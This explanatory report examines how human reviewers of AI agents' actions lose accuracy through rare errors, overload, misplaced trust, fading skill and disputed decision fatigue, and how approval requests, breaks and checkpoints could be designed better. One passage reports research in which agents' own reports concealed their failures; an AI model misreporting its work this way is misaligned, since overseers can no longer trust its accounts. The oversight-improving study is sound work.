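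If reviewers miss errors because bad actions are rare, their misses should depend on the share of bad actions, not the time of day. Even a fully rested reviewer may miss errors if they know that the agents are nearly always right. They should also stop fewer correct actions, because they refuse fewer actions overall. Simple remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them increased detection. That remedy mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms.

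Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as agents improve, because errors become rarer. Suppose an improvement cuts the invented company's bad actions from 8 a day to 2, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 25% to 40% as a result. The number of bad actions that get past the reviewer still falls, from 2 a day to 0.8, but this is a reduction by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 4 for the agents alone. A company that expected the miss rate to stay the same would overestimate its gain.

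Nearly all of this research is about searching images. Finding a duplicate refund is a different kind of search, because the reviewer has to open a second record and compare two dates. Reviewers are probably tempted to stop early there too, and the temptation may be greater because each further record takes a click, but experiments with images can't show how large the effect would be.

### Too many tasks, or too much trust

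Overload occurs when work demands more attention and working memory at one moment than a person has. Errors should increase as soon as the demand does and fall again when it eases, whether early or late in a shift.

Misplaced trust also comes from the agent's record. People check less after a long run of good proposals, and check more again after seeing a failure. This can look like the rare-target effect, since a reliable agent makes few errors, but people miss rare targets even without a machine to rely on.

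*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, reports experiments on how well people catch an automatic system's failures. In a simple flight simulation, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system failed to correct a fault, and the participant had to notice. Participants caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all of the failures even when reliability was constant.

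The poor result therefore occurred only when the person had other things to do and the machine behaved consistently. Someone who supervises several agents while answering their own email is in much the same position. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, drone operators often failed to notice that a vehicle needed their attention, which is further evidence that several semi-independent machines can require more attention than one person can give.

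People also trust agents in ways that don't depend on a gauge. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are usually right, but they fail in the cases that companies employ reviewers to catch, such as when an agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a defect.

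### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's argument implies that supervising agents erodes the skill needed to judge their work. If so, the loss should appear over months, and a night's sleep or a lighter workload would not reverse it. The clearest sign would be worse performance when the person works without help.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the system before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

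The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. It also measured unaided searching rather than supervision of a system. Still, a reviewer who can no longer find an adenoma alone is unlikely to notice that a machine has missed one. Mitchell and colleagues are more worried about newcomers, who may never acquire the skill. A company would run that risk if it hired people only to approve refunds and never had them settle a complaint themselves.

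### How to measure the load

The most widely used measure of mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they performed. In the original version, they also choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight.

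Suppose a reviewer gives the following ratings after a morning of approvals.

| Scale | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |

The plain average is 50, and the weighted score is 66. Many researchers skip the weighting to save time, which in desk work lets the irrelevant physical scale lower the score. Either way, reviewers give their ratings after the work, and the score blends quiet and frantic periods. It can also be badly misleading, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will find the work easy and report a low load.

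Another way to measure workload is to give people a second, simple task and see how well they do it. Slower reactions suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a clocklike device for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they missed more double steps and reacted more slowly to the lights. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. But the second task adds to the load it is supposed to measure, and some people will keep doing it well at the expense of the main task.

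Eye and heart measurements don't interrupt a reviewer's work. With mental effort, pupils widen and the time between heartbeats tends to vary less. But screen brightness also affects pupil size, and coffee, movement and worry also affect heartbeats. Eye tracking is more useful for checking whether a reviewer looked at a detail such as an account number, although a reviewer can look at a wrong number without noticing the error.

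The company ultimately cares about reviewers' performance over time, and measuring it requires planted tests or other cases with known answers. People often keep their results steady for a while by trying harder, so the catch rate alone can hide a problem and is more informative alongside a measure of load. If the catch rate is low and the load is high, the reviewer probably has too much to do. If both are low, the reviewer has probably stopped engaging with the requests, and a shorter queue may change little.

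### The dispute over decision fatigue

Many people who worry about reviewers also think that deciding is itself exhausting. On this view, each decision uses up mental effort, and people choose the easiest option as they make more decisions.

The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after the meal. The researchers suggested that tired judges chose the easier option of leaving prisoners where they were. Refusals took less time than favourable rulings (5.2 minutes against 7.4), and their written verdicts were about half as long.

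This conclusion holds only if the cases late in a session resemble the early ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, learned from people involved in the hearings that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break. Within each prison's group, prisoners without a lawyer usually came last, and they won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

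In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) found a subtler problem that arises even if cases come in random order. Suppose a judge has five minutes left before lunch and puts off any case that looks too long to finish. With the average times above, about 46% of the unfavourable cases would fit into those five minutes, but only 12% of the favourable ones. The last rulings before lunch will then be mostly refusals, even though the judge decides each case the same way at any hour. The postponed case opens the next session, which helps produce the jump in favourable rulings after the meal. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires or makes errors, and the resulting curve was much like the real one.

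The original effect is also suspiciously large. A fall from 65% to 5% is more than twice the size psychologists conventionally call large, while a joint replication by 23 laboratories found that mental depletion had almost no effect on performance. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could have produced the parole pattern.

Newer parole data support a smaller effect. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 further rulings, in which the share of successful requests fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. It tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were managing their time as he had suggested. This isn't an independent replication, because two of the researchers also worked on the original study and the rulings come from the same setting. It remains unclear why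 outcomes vary with the order of parole cases, and these figures are not a sound basis for planning a reviewer's shift.

#### Nurses on the telephone

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, designed a much stricter test by fixing their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. The data covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. For each call, a nurse uses a five-point scale to rate how urgently the patient needs care.

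Early in the afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and calls reach both groups in essentially random order. In about 9,600 such calls, the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls on average, while the afternoon nurses had worked just over half an hour and handled four. The morning nurses were no more likely to choose their own usual rating for that type of complaint or a higher, more cautious one, although both would be expected if making decisions wore people out. There was also no sign of this effect in a comparison of calls just before and just after a break. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue made no difference as under the predicted effect.

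The result is strong evidence against a large, general effect of fatigue, but it does not settle whether fatigue makes people worse at reviewing agents. The nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift, with nearly five minutes between calls, and each caller told them something new. A person reviewing 400 requests has little variety and no such pauses. Andersson and colleagues also measured how the nurses' choices shifted, not whether they were right, so tired nurses who made more mistakes in both directions could have produced the same averages.

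Other large data sets suggest the opposite. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. However, companies may also be harder to predict on days when analysts issue many forecasts. Similarly, in Andersson and colleagues' pilot data, ratings changed with the time of day in a way that looked like fatigue but could equally have reflected different patients calling at different hours. A manager who plots override rates by the hour has the same problem if the agents handle routine refunds in the morning and disputed ones after lunch.

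### What workers report

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 workers at large American companies for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The figure was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders.

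Overseeing agents was the most tiring use of AI. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that people whose jobs involved a high degree of AI oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little. People who handed routine tasks to AI had less burnout, but not necessarily less mental fatigue. In CBS News's *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, one user blamed uneven waiting times. A task might take five seconds, fifty seconds or five minutes, so the user keeps several windows open and constantly switches between tasks.

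These answers agree well with the research on overload and with the developers who told Long and colleagues that they lost track of their sessions, but they are weak evidence of cause. The people who oversee the most agents are often early adopters and high performers, who may have demanding jobs with or without AI. "Brain fry" is also defined as fatigue caused by AI, so anyone who reports it has to accept that explanation. Affected workers reported more errors, but a survey doesn't record which decisions were wrong. Nor does fatigue reliably show how well someone reviews, since an exhausted reviewer can still catch every error and one who feels fine may have stopped paying attention to the requests.

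### Twice the output, half the comments

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what reviewers did at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double engineers' output, measured by merged pull requests, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

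The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and the typical request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Because the number of developers also grew, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many requests to review, and the requests were longer.

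| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, so the falling share that received comments may not mean that reviewers became less careful. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, about 390 received a human review with comments and 110 received no human review. Over an equal period later, there were 3,100 pull requests, of which about 650 received a human review with comments and 990 received no human review, but there were also 50% more reviewers. He et al. likewise found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

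People seem to have done a fairly fixed amount of detailed review, while the additional code was approved without comment or went to software. Rested reviewers might do the same, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model of the queue. A reviewer may also read a change closely and find nothing to say, so approval without comment doesn't prove neglect.

#### Why reverts are not enough

Despite the thinner human review, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise and if anything fell slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, and He and colleagues take it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviews may have caught problems that people no longer looked for.

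But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Undiscovered security holes, code that works but is hard to maintain, and defects in changes that other work already depends on produce no reverts.

The revert rate can stay constant while many more defects get through. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 changes are defective, reviewers catch 20, and developers later revert 10 of the 20 that reviewers missed. The revert rate is 1%. Now suppose the company makes 2,000 changes, 80 of them defective. Reviewers still catch 20, so they miss 60, and developers revert 20 of those. The revert rate is still 1%, although three times as many defects reached the product. It stays the same because developers revert a third of the missed defects instead of half, perhaps because they can now have an AI write a repair so quickly.

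The data contain a hint of such repairs. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's bug-fix requests had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with new defects or with old ones that developers finally had time to fix. They found that in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. To learn what the reviewers missed, the company would have to re-examine a random sample of merged changes, including unreviewed ones, and count defects by the month of the change, not the month of discovery.

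### An experiment to separate the causes

Direct evidence that people review agents' requests worse as a session goes on comes chiefly from Anthropic's experiment. Time worked and prompts answered increased together in that experiment, so the fall from 17% to 5% could equally reflect declining vigilance, habituation or decision fatigue. The tiring reviewer in Turan's work is simulated. The evidence for overload is stronger, because drone operators, developers with parallel sessions and the reviewers at He and colleagues' company all faced more work than they could attend to. Arguments about the effects of rare errors, long periods of watching and fading skill still rely on analogies with X-ray images, radar and medicine.

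An experiment could separate the causes by varying them independently. Each participant would review either 30 or 90 requests, spread over either one hour or three. Participants would have 30 seconds for each request, so that a longer queue did not also mean less time per decision. Between requests, they would keep watching the agents' activity log, since other work might act as a break. Either 1 in 30 or 6 in 30 of the requests would be bad, and the researchers would tell participants the share at the start. Requests would arrive one at a time, either from one agent on one job or from six agents on six jobs.

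At the end, every participant would receive the same planted bad action and, separately, the same harmless look-alike. Two smaller variations would help distinguish causes that would otherwise produce the same results. Half of the participants would hear that the agents had an excellent record, and the other half that they were new. Within each group, half would see the planted request in an unfamiliar layout.

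| Cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | More misses after three hours than after one, with the same number of requests |
| Habituation | More misses after 90 requests than after 30, but only in the familiar layout |
| Decision fatigue | More misses after 90 requests than after 30, in either layout |
| Rare errors | More misses when 1 request in 30 is bad, even after one hour |
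| Overload | More misses with six agents than with one |
| Misplaced trust | More misses among participants who heard that the agents had an excellent record |

The four main variations give 16 combinations, so the study would need 320 participants to have 20 in each. Each comparison would use all 320, with 160 on each side, which gives a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 60%. Testing whether two causes make each other worse, such as whether long hours matter more with six agents, would take about four times as many participants to detect a difference of the same size.

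Loss of skill takes longer than an afternoon to appear. To test for it, the company could randomly assign some new employees to settle refunds themselves and others to approve the agents' refunds, then test both groups after six months on the same set of refunds with planted errors. The approvers would have seen far more refunds by then, so either group might do better. If the approvers still caught fewer errors, the company would know that approving refunds had been a poor way to learn how to judge them.

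## Designing approval requests and reviewers' work

A company doesn't have to wait for such experiments before it improves what its reviewers see and how they work.

### What a request should contain

In the case of account 4417, where "please cancel" could mean the order or the account, the reviewer might receive this request: "The account agent wants to run delete_account(4417). Reason: customer asked to cancel. Approve or deny?" A careful person could easily approve it. A usable version would look like this:

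| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Permanently delete account 4417, belonging to Anna Berg |
| Started by | Account subagent, told by the orchestrator to "delete account 4417" |
| Instruction said to authorise it | Manager, 9:02: "Deal with today's cancellations" |
| Customer's words | "Please cancel", in reply to a message about late order 88120 |
| Effects | Erases the order history, two warranties and 40 euros of credit |
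| Can it be undone? | No. Cancelling only the order would be reversible |
| Company records | Order 88120 is open and nine days late; the customer has not used the form for closing an account |
| Not established | Whether the customer meant the order or the account |
| Choices | Delete the account, cancel the order, ask the customer, or refuse |

This takes about half a minute to read and covers what practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues cared about: whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

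The subagent should not write the whole approval request. If it has misunderstood the customer, its account of the reasons will contain the same misunderstanding. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents' reports concealed their failures. The action and target should therefore come from the software that will carry out the deletion, and the order details from the order system. The request should quote the manager and customer verbatim.

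*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much such additions help. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into it several steps earlier. Each of four groups of 20 people saw requests in a different form.

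| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Exact action, user's instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

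Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. The last display added one sentence stating what the file contained and where it would go, with links to the relevant log entries. Compared with the plain log, it reduced approvals of unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range was from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

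Reviewers took 17 seconds longer per request with the fullest display than with the short description. That would add 17 minutes to a day with 60 requests and nearly two hours to a day with 400, so detailed requests are practical only if a company doesn't send too many.

The sentence about the consequence also has to be accurate. Software produced it by recording every action and tracking which files the agent had made from which others. In a separate test, it detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without a record of those steps. If the software misses a violation, the reviewer may see a reassuring summary of a harmful action. The study did not test whether people would notice a wrong summary.

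A company should not judge a new display by how fast or confident its reviewers become. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who used a redesigned record of an agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Confidence was equally unreliable as a sign of the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

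### How experienced developers review

Approval screens have to work with the shortcuts that people develop when they use agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers restricted agents in advance through settings and standing instructions, planned the work with them, and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, perhaps because they had divided the work into small tasks that finished quickly.

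Several developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done, and assumed that if the plan looked good, the output was good too. One looked only at the plan and the end result and did not care what happened in between. But many of the faults that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced in failed runs arose only while agents were carrying out the steps. A plan to "process today's cancellations" could also cover the deletion of account 4417 without mentioning it. Software could make relying on the plan safer by listing every consequential action that the plan did not specifically mention.

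The developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a programming language or library, so they checked least where they were least able to spot a mistake. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

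Correcting agents created more work for developers. Some found that an agent rarely got back on track after they redirected it, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. These developers also felt they had to reread all the code after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. A screen that marks every change since the last review, including changes nobody asked for, would reduce this rereading.

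Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Agents also work for much longer now, so people may have more reason to watch them, but developers still rely on planning. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrated their supervision on planning, and that some had several agents work on a plan and used their disagreements to find gaps in it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and 99 survey responses, also found that experienced developers kept control through planning and close supervision, and gave agents only a few tasks at a time.

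### Letting people change the plan

Letting people edit a plan they rely on seems sensible, though few may edit it directly. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people made or analysed spreadsheets, once with an agent that started immediately and once with one that first asked questions and proposed an editable plan. Only 10 changed the first plan in any way, and only 2 edited it directly, although 14 praised being able to do so.

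The agent's questions were more useful. Participants answered 88 of the 99, and the answers supplied 44% of their requirements. With planning, they needed fewer rounds of correction afterwards (an average of 1.4 instead of 2.2), but the whole task took longer (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8) and the finished spreadsheets were much the same. For the unclear cancellation, an agent that asks "the order or the account?" would probably help more than one that gives the manager a plan to rearrange. The study included no planted errors, so it can't show whether planning helps people catch them.

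Plans for several agents are harder to edit because a change to one agent's task can affect the others. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people at a research laboratory faulty plans for a team of agents, drawn as boxes connected by arrows. In the basic version, participants could comment on the whole plan or edit single boxes by hand. An advanced version also let them comment on a selected part and could merge or split tasks automatically. Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic version, although automatic merging and splitting took less mental effort than editing by hand. Late in their sessions, they began to accept plausible intermediate results that they would have checked earlier.

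The same researchers tested how well a language model revised faulty plans for mathematics problems. The revised plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan in response to feedback, but about 55% of the time when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. A reviewer who corrects one subagent's task should therefore see the whole plan again before the agents start.

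People feel in control more reliably when they can edit. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people who could edit a robot's plan felt more in control than people who saw no plan, but reported a higher workload than those who could only view one. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that paused at each step so that users could correct it. Users felt more in control and wrote shorter corrections. *Plover* (2026) describes a screen that labels each plan as a draft, a proposal or locked, because people in an earlier study had lost track of changes.

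Long and colleagues built a tool for following several agents at once. It made it much easier to notice which agent needed help, but it did not clearly improve control. The point at which people step in may matter more than the display they use. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The oversight method had more effect on how many problematic actions people were exposed to than on how well they corrected them.

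### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a decision so that people reason about it before they accept a machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

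When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with one of the three designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% in the comparison group. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People who had no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all questions, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, the designs made no difference to accuracy. The experiment also found no significant difference among the three designs, so it doesn't show which is best.

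Participants rated these designs somewhat more complex than immediate advice, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. Those who liked or trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose the design its reviewers liked best might choose a bad one. A 30-second wait would also add 3 hours and 20 minutes a day if applied to all 400 of the invented company's actions, but only half an hour if applied to 60.

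Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the agent's proposal suits some requests better than others. A reviewer can read a complaint and decide between a full refund, a partial refund and none. This is much harder when the proposal is a technical command the reviewer would never have thought of, so a question about the proposal may be more practical.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

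People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the assumptions question and no question was not. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question more helpful than the assumptions question. Neither question noticeably increased mental workload.

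A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite result. The odds of a correct assessment were less than half as high for people who answered the assumptions question as for people who had no question. But this analysis also reverses the raw results on which tasks were harder, which suggests that right and wrong answers may have been swapped in the coding. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve the contradiction, the experiment is weak support for either question.

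Companies could also require reviewers to write a reason for each approval, but none of these experiments tested this. People can paste the same sentence every time, much as doctors pick "will monitor" to dismiss an alert. These interruptions may also lose their effect with repetition, and participants saw them at most a few dozen times, too few to show whether the effect lasts. A company would do best to keep them for the few actions that could do serious harm.

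### Proposals for developers and employers

Mitchell and colleagues divide responsibility between the developers who build agents and the employers who use them. Developers would add pauses and questions at important moments, group related actions, and have software check whatever needs no judgement. Employers would organise training, breaks and rotation, and choose reviewers with the skill and motive to refuse requests. The table shows how far each of these measures has been tested, and also covers editable plans and the authority to stop work.

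| Measure | Who provides it | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests arranged around consequences | Developers | Tested with AI agents | Fewer unsafe approvals than with a short prompt |
| Editable plans | Developers | Tested with AI agents | More sense of control, no clear gain in results |
| Software checks before human review | Developers | Tested with AI agents | In 120 attacked runs, one agent's harmful runs fell from 52 to 6 |
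| Own judgement first, or a delay | Developers | Tested elsewhere | People followed wrong advice less often |
| Question about assumptions | Developers | Tested elsewhere | Contradictory results with AI-written plans |
| Review of related actions in groups | Developers | Only proposed | None |
| Breaks | Employers | Tested elsewhere | Restored attention in watching tasks |
| Rotation | Employers | Tested elsewhere | Laboratory work on moving tasks between people and machines |
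| Regular practice without AI | Employers | Only proposed | Signs of skill loss among doctors |
| Training to judge AI output and notice one's own fatigue | Employers | Only proposed | None |
| Reviewers who gain nothing from approving | Employers | Only proposed | Cases where targets discouraged refusals |
| Authority to stop work | Employers | Only proposed | Cases where managers discouraged overrides |

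The software checks come from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They also reduced the number of legitimate jobs the agent completed from 104 to 100 out of 120.

#### Grouping requests

A single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, according to Wang, Li and Tian. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. To work this way on refunds and letters, agents would have to prepare the actions without carrying them out.

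A company should group actions according to the errors it most wants to catch. Grouping everything about one complaint lets the reviewer see a refund and a refusal letter side by side. Grouping 20 refunds for late parcels saves the reviewer time and makes an unusual amount easier to spot, but the reviewer will not see a letter that contradicts one of the refunds. If 2% of actions are bad and errors are independent, a group of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one bad action. The reviewer must be able to refuse one item without rejecting the rest, and a single button that approves the whole group would be risky.

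#### Breaks, rotation and practice

Breaks restored attention in watching tasks, but the Swedish nurses' decisions did not change after a break. A company should therefore compare its own reviewers' catch rates before and after breaks, then set a break schedule.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between different tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Working without AI some of the time also preserves skill. A reviewer in the invented company could settle ten complaints by hand each week and then compare the answers with what the agents proposed. This would give the reviewer practice and the company independent judgements to check its agents against. For long jobs, Mitchell and colleagues also propose having several people share the oversight in shifts. Each handover then needs time for a briefing so that the next reviewer knows what the agents have already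 done.

#### Who reviews, and who may stop the agents

Mitchell and colleagues want the reviewer to be someone who does not benefit from the approval. But a developer who runs a coding agent is usually both its user and its reviewer, and wants the task finished. A second person could approve consequential actions, as many software teams already require for code that people write.

Their list omits the authority to stop work, which an employer could easily add. A reviewer who finds one contradictory refund may have reason to think the orchestrator has misread the whole job, but refusing that refund leaves the other subagents running. The reviewer should be able to pause every agent on the job without asking a manager, and the company should decide beforehand who may restart them. The company should also accept some mistaken stops, because reviewers will soon learn not to use the power if managers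 treat each mistake as a failure.

### Objections to the proposals

Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. First, a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Second, agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first reply is convincing, because misjudging a web page does no harm until somebody acts on it. The second shows that adaptation is difficult, but not that the loss of skill will be large or permanent.

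Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs can only partly solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, people seldom study them in detail, and no screen can make up for an exhausting shift. The experiment in which a clearer record raised confidence without improving accuracy supports their argument. However, the large effect of adding basic facts to a request shows that many current screens could be much better.

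They also doubt that better-trained agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They note that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and argue that some failures will remain because users' needs can conflict. They also hypothesise a feedback loop, but do not show that it has happened. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident, oversimplified plans over plans that help people find mistakes. This risk is plausible, and developers could reduce it by independently checking a sample of approvals before training on them.

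These replies don't settle whether software should review most actions instead. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer stopped far more of the plainly dangerous commands than people did, and a better approval screen might not close that gap. The case for human review is stronger when the decision depends on something missing from the records, such as whether Anna Berg meant her order or her account, though the reviewer may still have to ask her.

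## Deciding when to add, move or remove a checkpoint

If software stops more dangerous commands than people do, a company has to ask which human checkpoints are still worth keeping. A checkpoint prevents some harm but takes time and attention, and the balance differs greatly by type of action.

### What a checkpoint is worth

For N requests, the value of a checkpoint is

value = N × [p × c × M − (1 − p) × f × S − R − D] − A.

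As before, p is the share of requests that are bad, c is the catch rate, f is the false-stop rate and R is the cost of one review. M is the harm a bad action does if it runs, minus any that would be repaired later. S is the cost of a false stop, and D is the cost of delaying one request. A is the harm that gets through in other decisions because the reviewer has less attention for them.

Suppose the invented company pays its reviewer 30 euros an hour and considers checkpoints for two kinds of action. The agents change 100 delivery addresses a day. A wrong change costs 40 euros if the parcel is lost, but an automatic confirmation email lets customers correct three quarters of the mistakes before dispatch, so M averages 10 euros. The agents also delete 100 accounts a year. A wrong deletion costs 2,000 euros and can't be repaired. In both cases, 2% of requests are bad, and the reviewer catches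 75% of these and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones.

| Euros per 100 requests | Address changes (one day) | Account deletions (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 15 | 3,000 |
| Review time (1 minute or 10 minutes each) | −50 | −500 |
| Delay | −5 | −100 |
| False stops | −2 | −10 |
| Attention taken from other decisions | −70 | 0 |
| Value of the checkpoint | −112 | 2,390 |

The 70 euros for attention is the least certain figure. It assumes that the reviewer has 60 other requests a day, 7 of them bad, and that reviewing address changes lowers the catch rate on those 7 from 75% to 70%. The reviewer would then miss an extra 0.35 bad actions a day, each costing 200 euros. Even if reviewing address changes took no attention from other requests, the address-change checkpoint would lose 42 euros a day.

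The deletion checkpoint has a wider margin. It is worth keeping as long as the reviewer catches more than about 15% of the bad deletions. At the reviewer's actual catch rate, it stops being worth keeping only if the agents improve until fewer than one deletion in about 250 is bad.

The same calculation works for comparing two places for one checkpoint. For example, moving the review of refusal letters to the combined output raises the catch rate for letters that contradict a refund but increases the delay. The move is worthwhile if the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra delay.

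### Why a low override rate is not enough

Both checkpoints in the example have an override rate of 2.5%. A manager who removed every checkpoint with a rate below 5% would save money on address changes and lose it on deletions, because the override rate doesn't measure how much harm each override prevents.

For rare actions, the record is also too short to judge the checkpoint by. The deletion reviewer stops 1.5 bad deletions a year on average, so in about one year in five they will stop none. The checkpoint then looks useless, although its expected value hasn't changed.

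IMDA advises organisations to track override rates and treats a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. If planted test cases confirm this, the organisation should repair the checkpoint or find a better reviewer. It should remove the checkpoint only if it would not be worth keeping even with an attentive reviewer, or if something else can do the same check.

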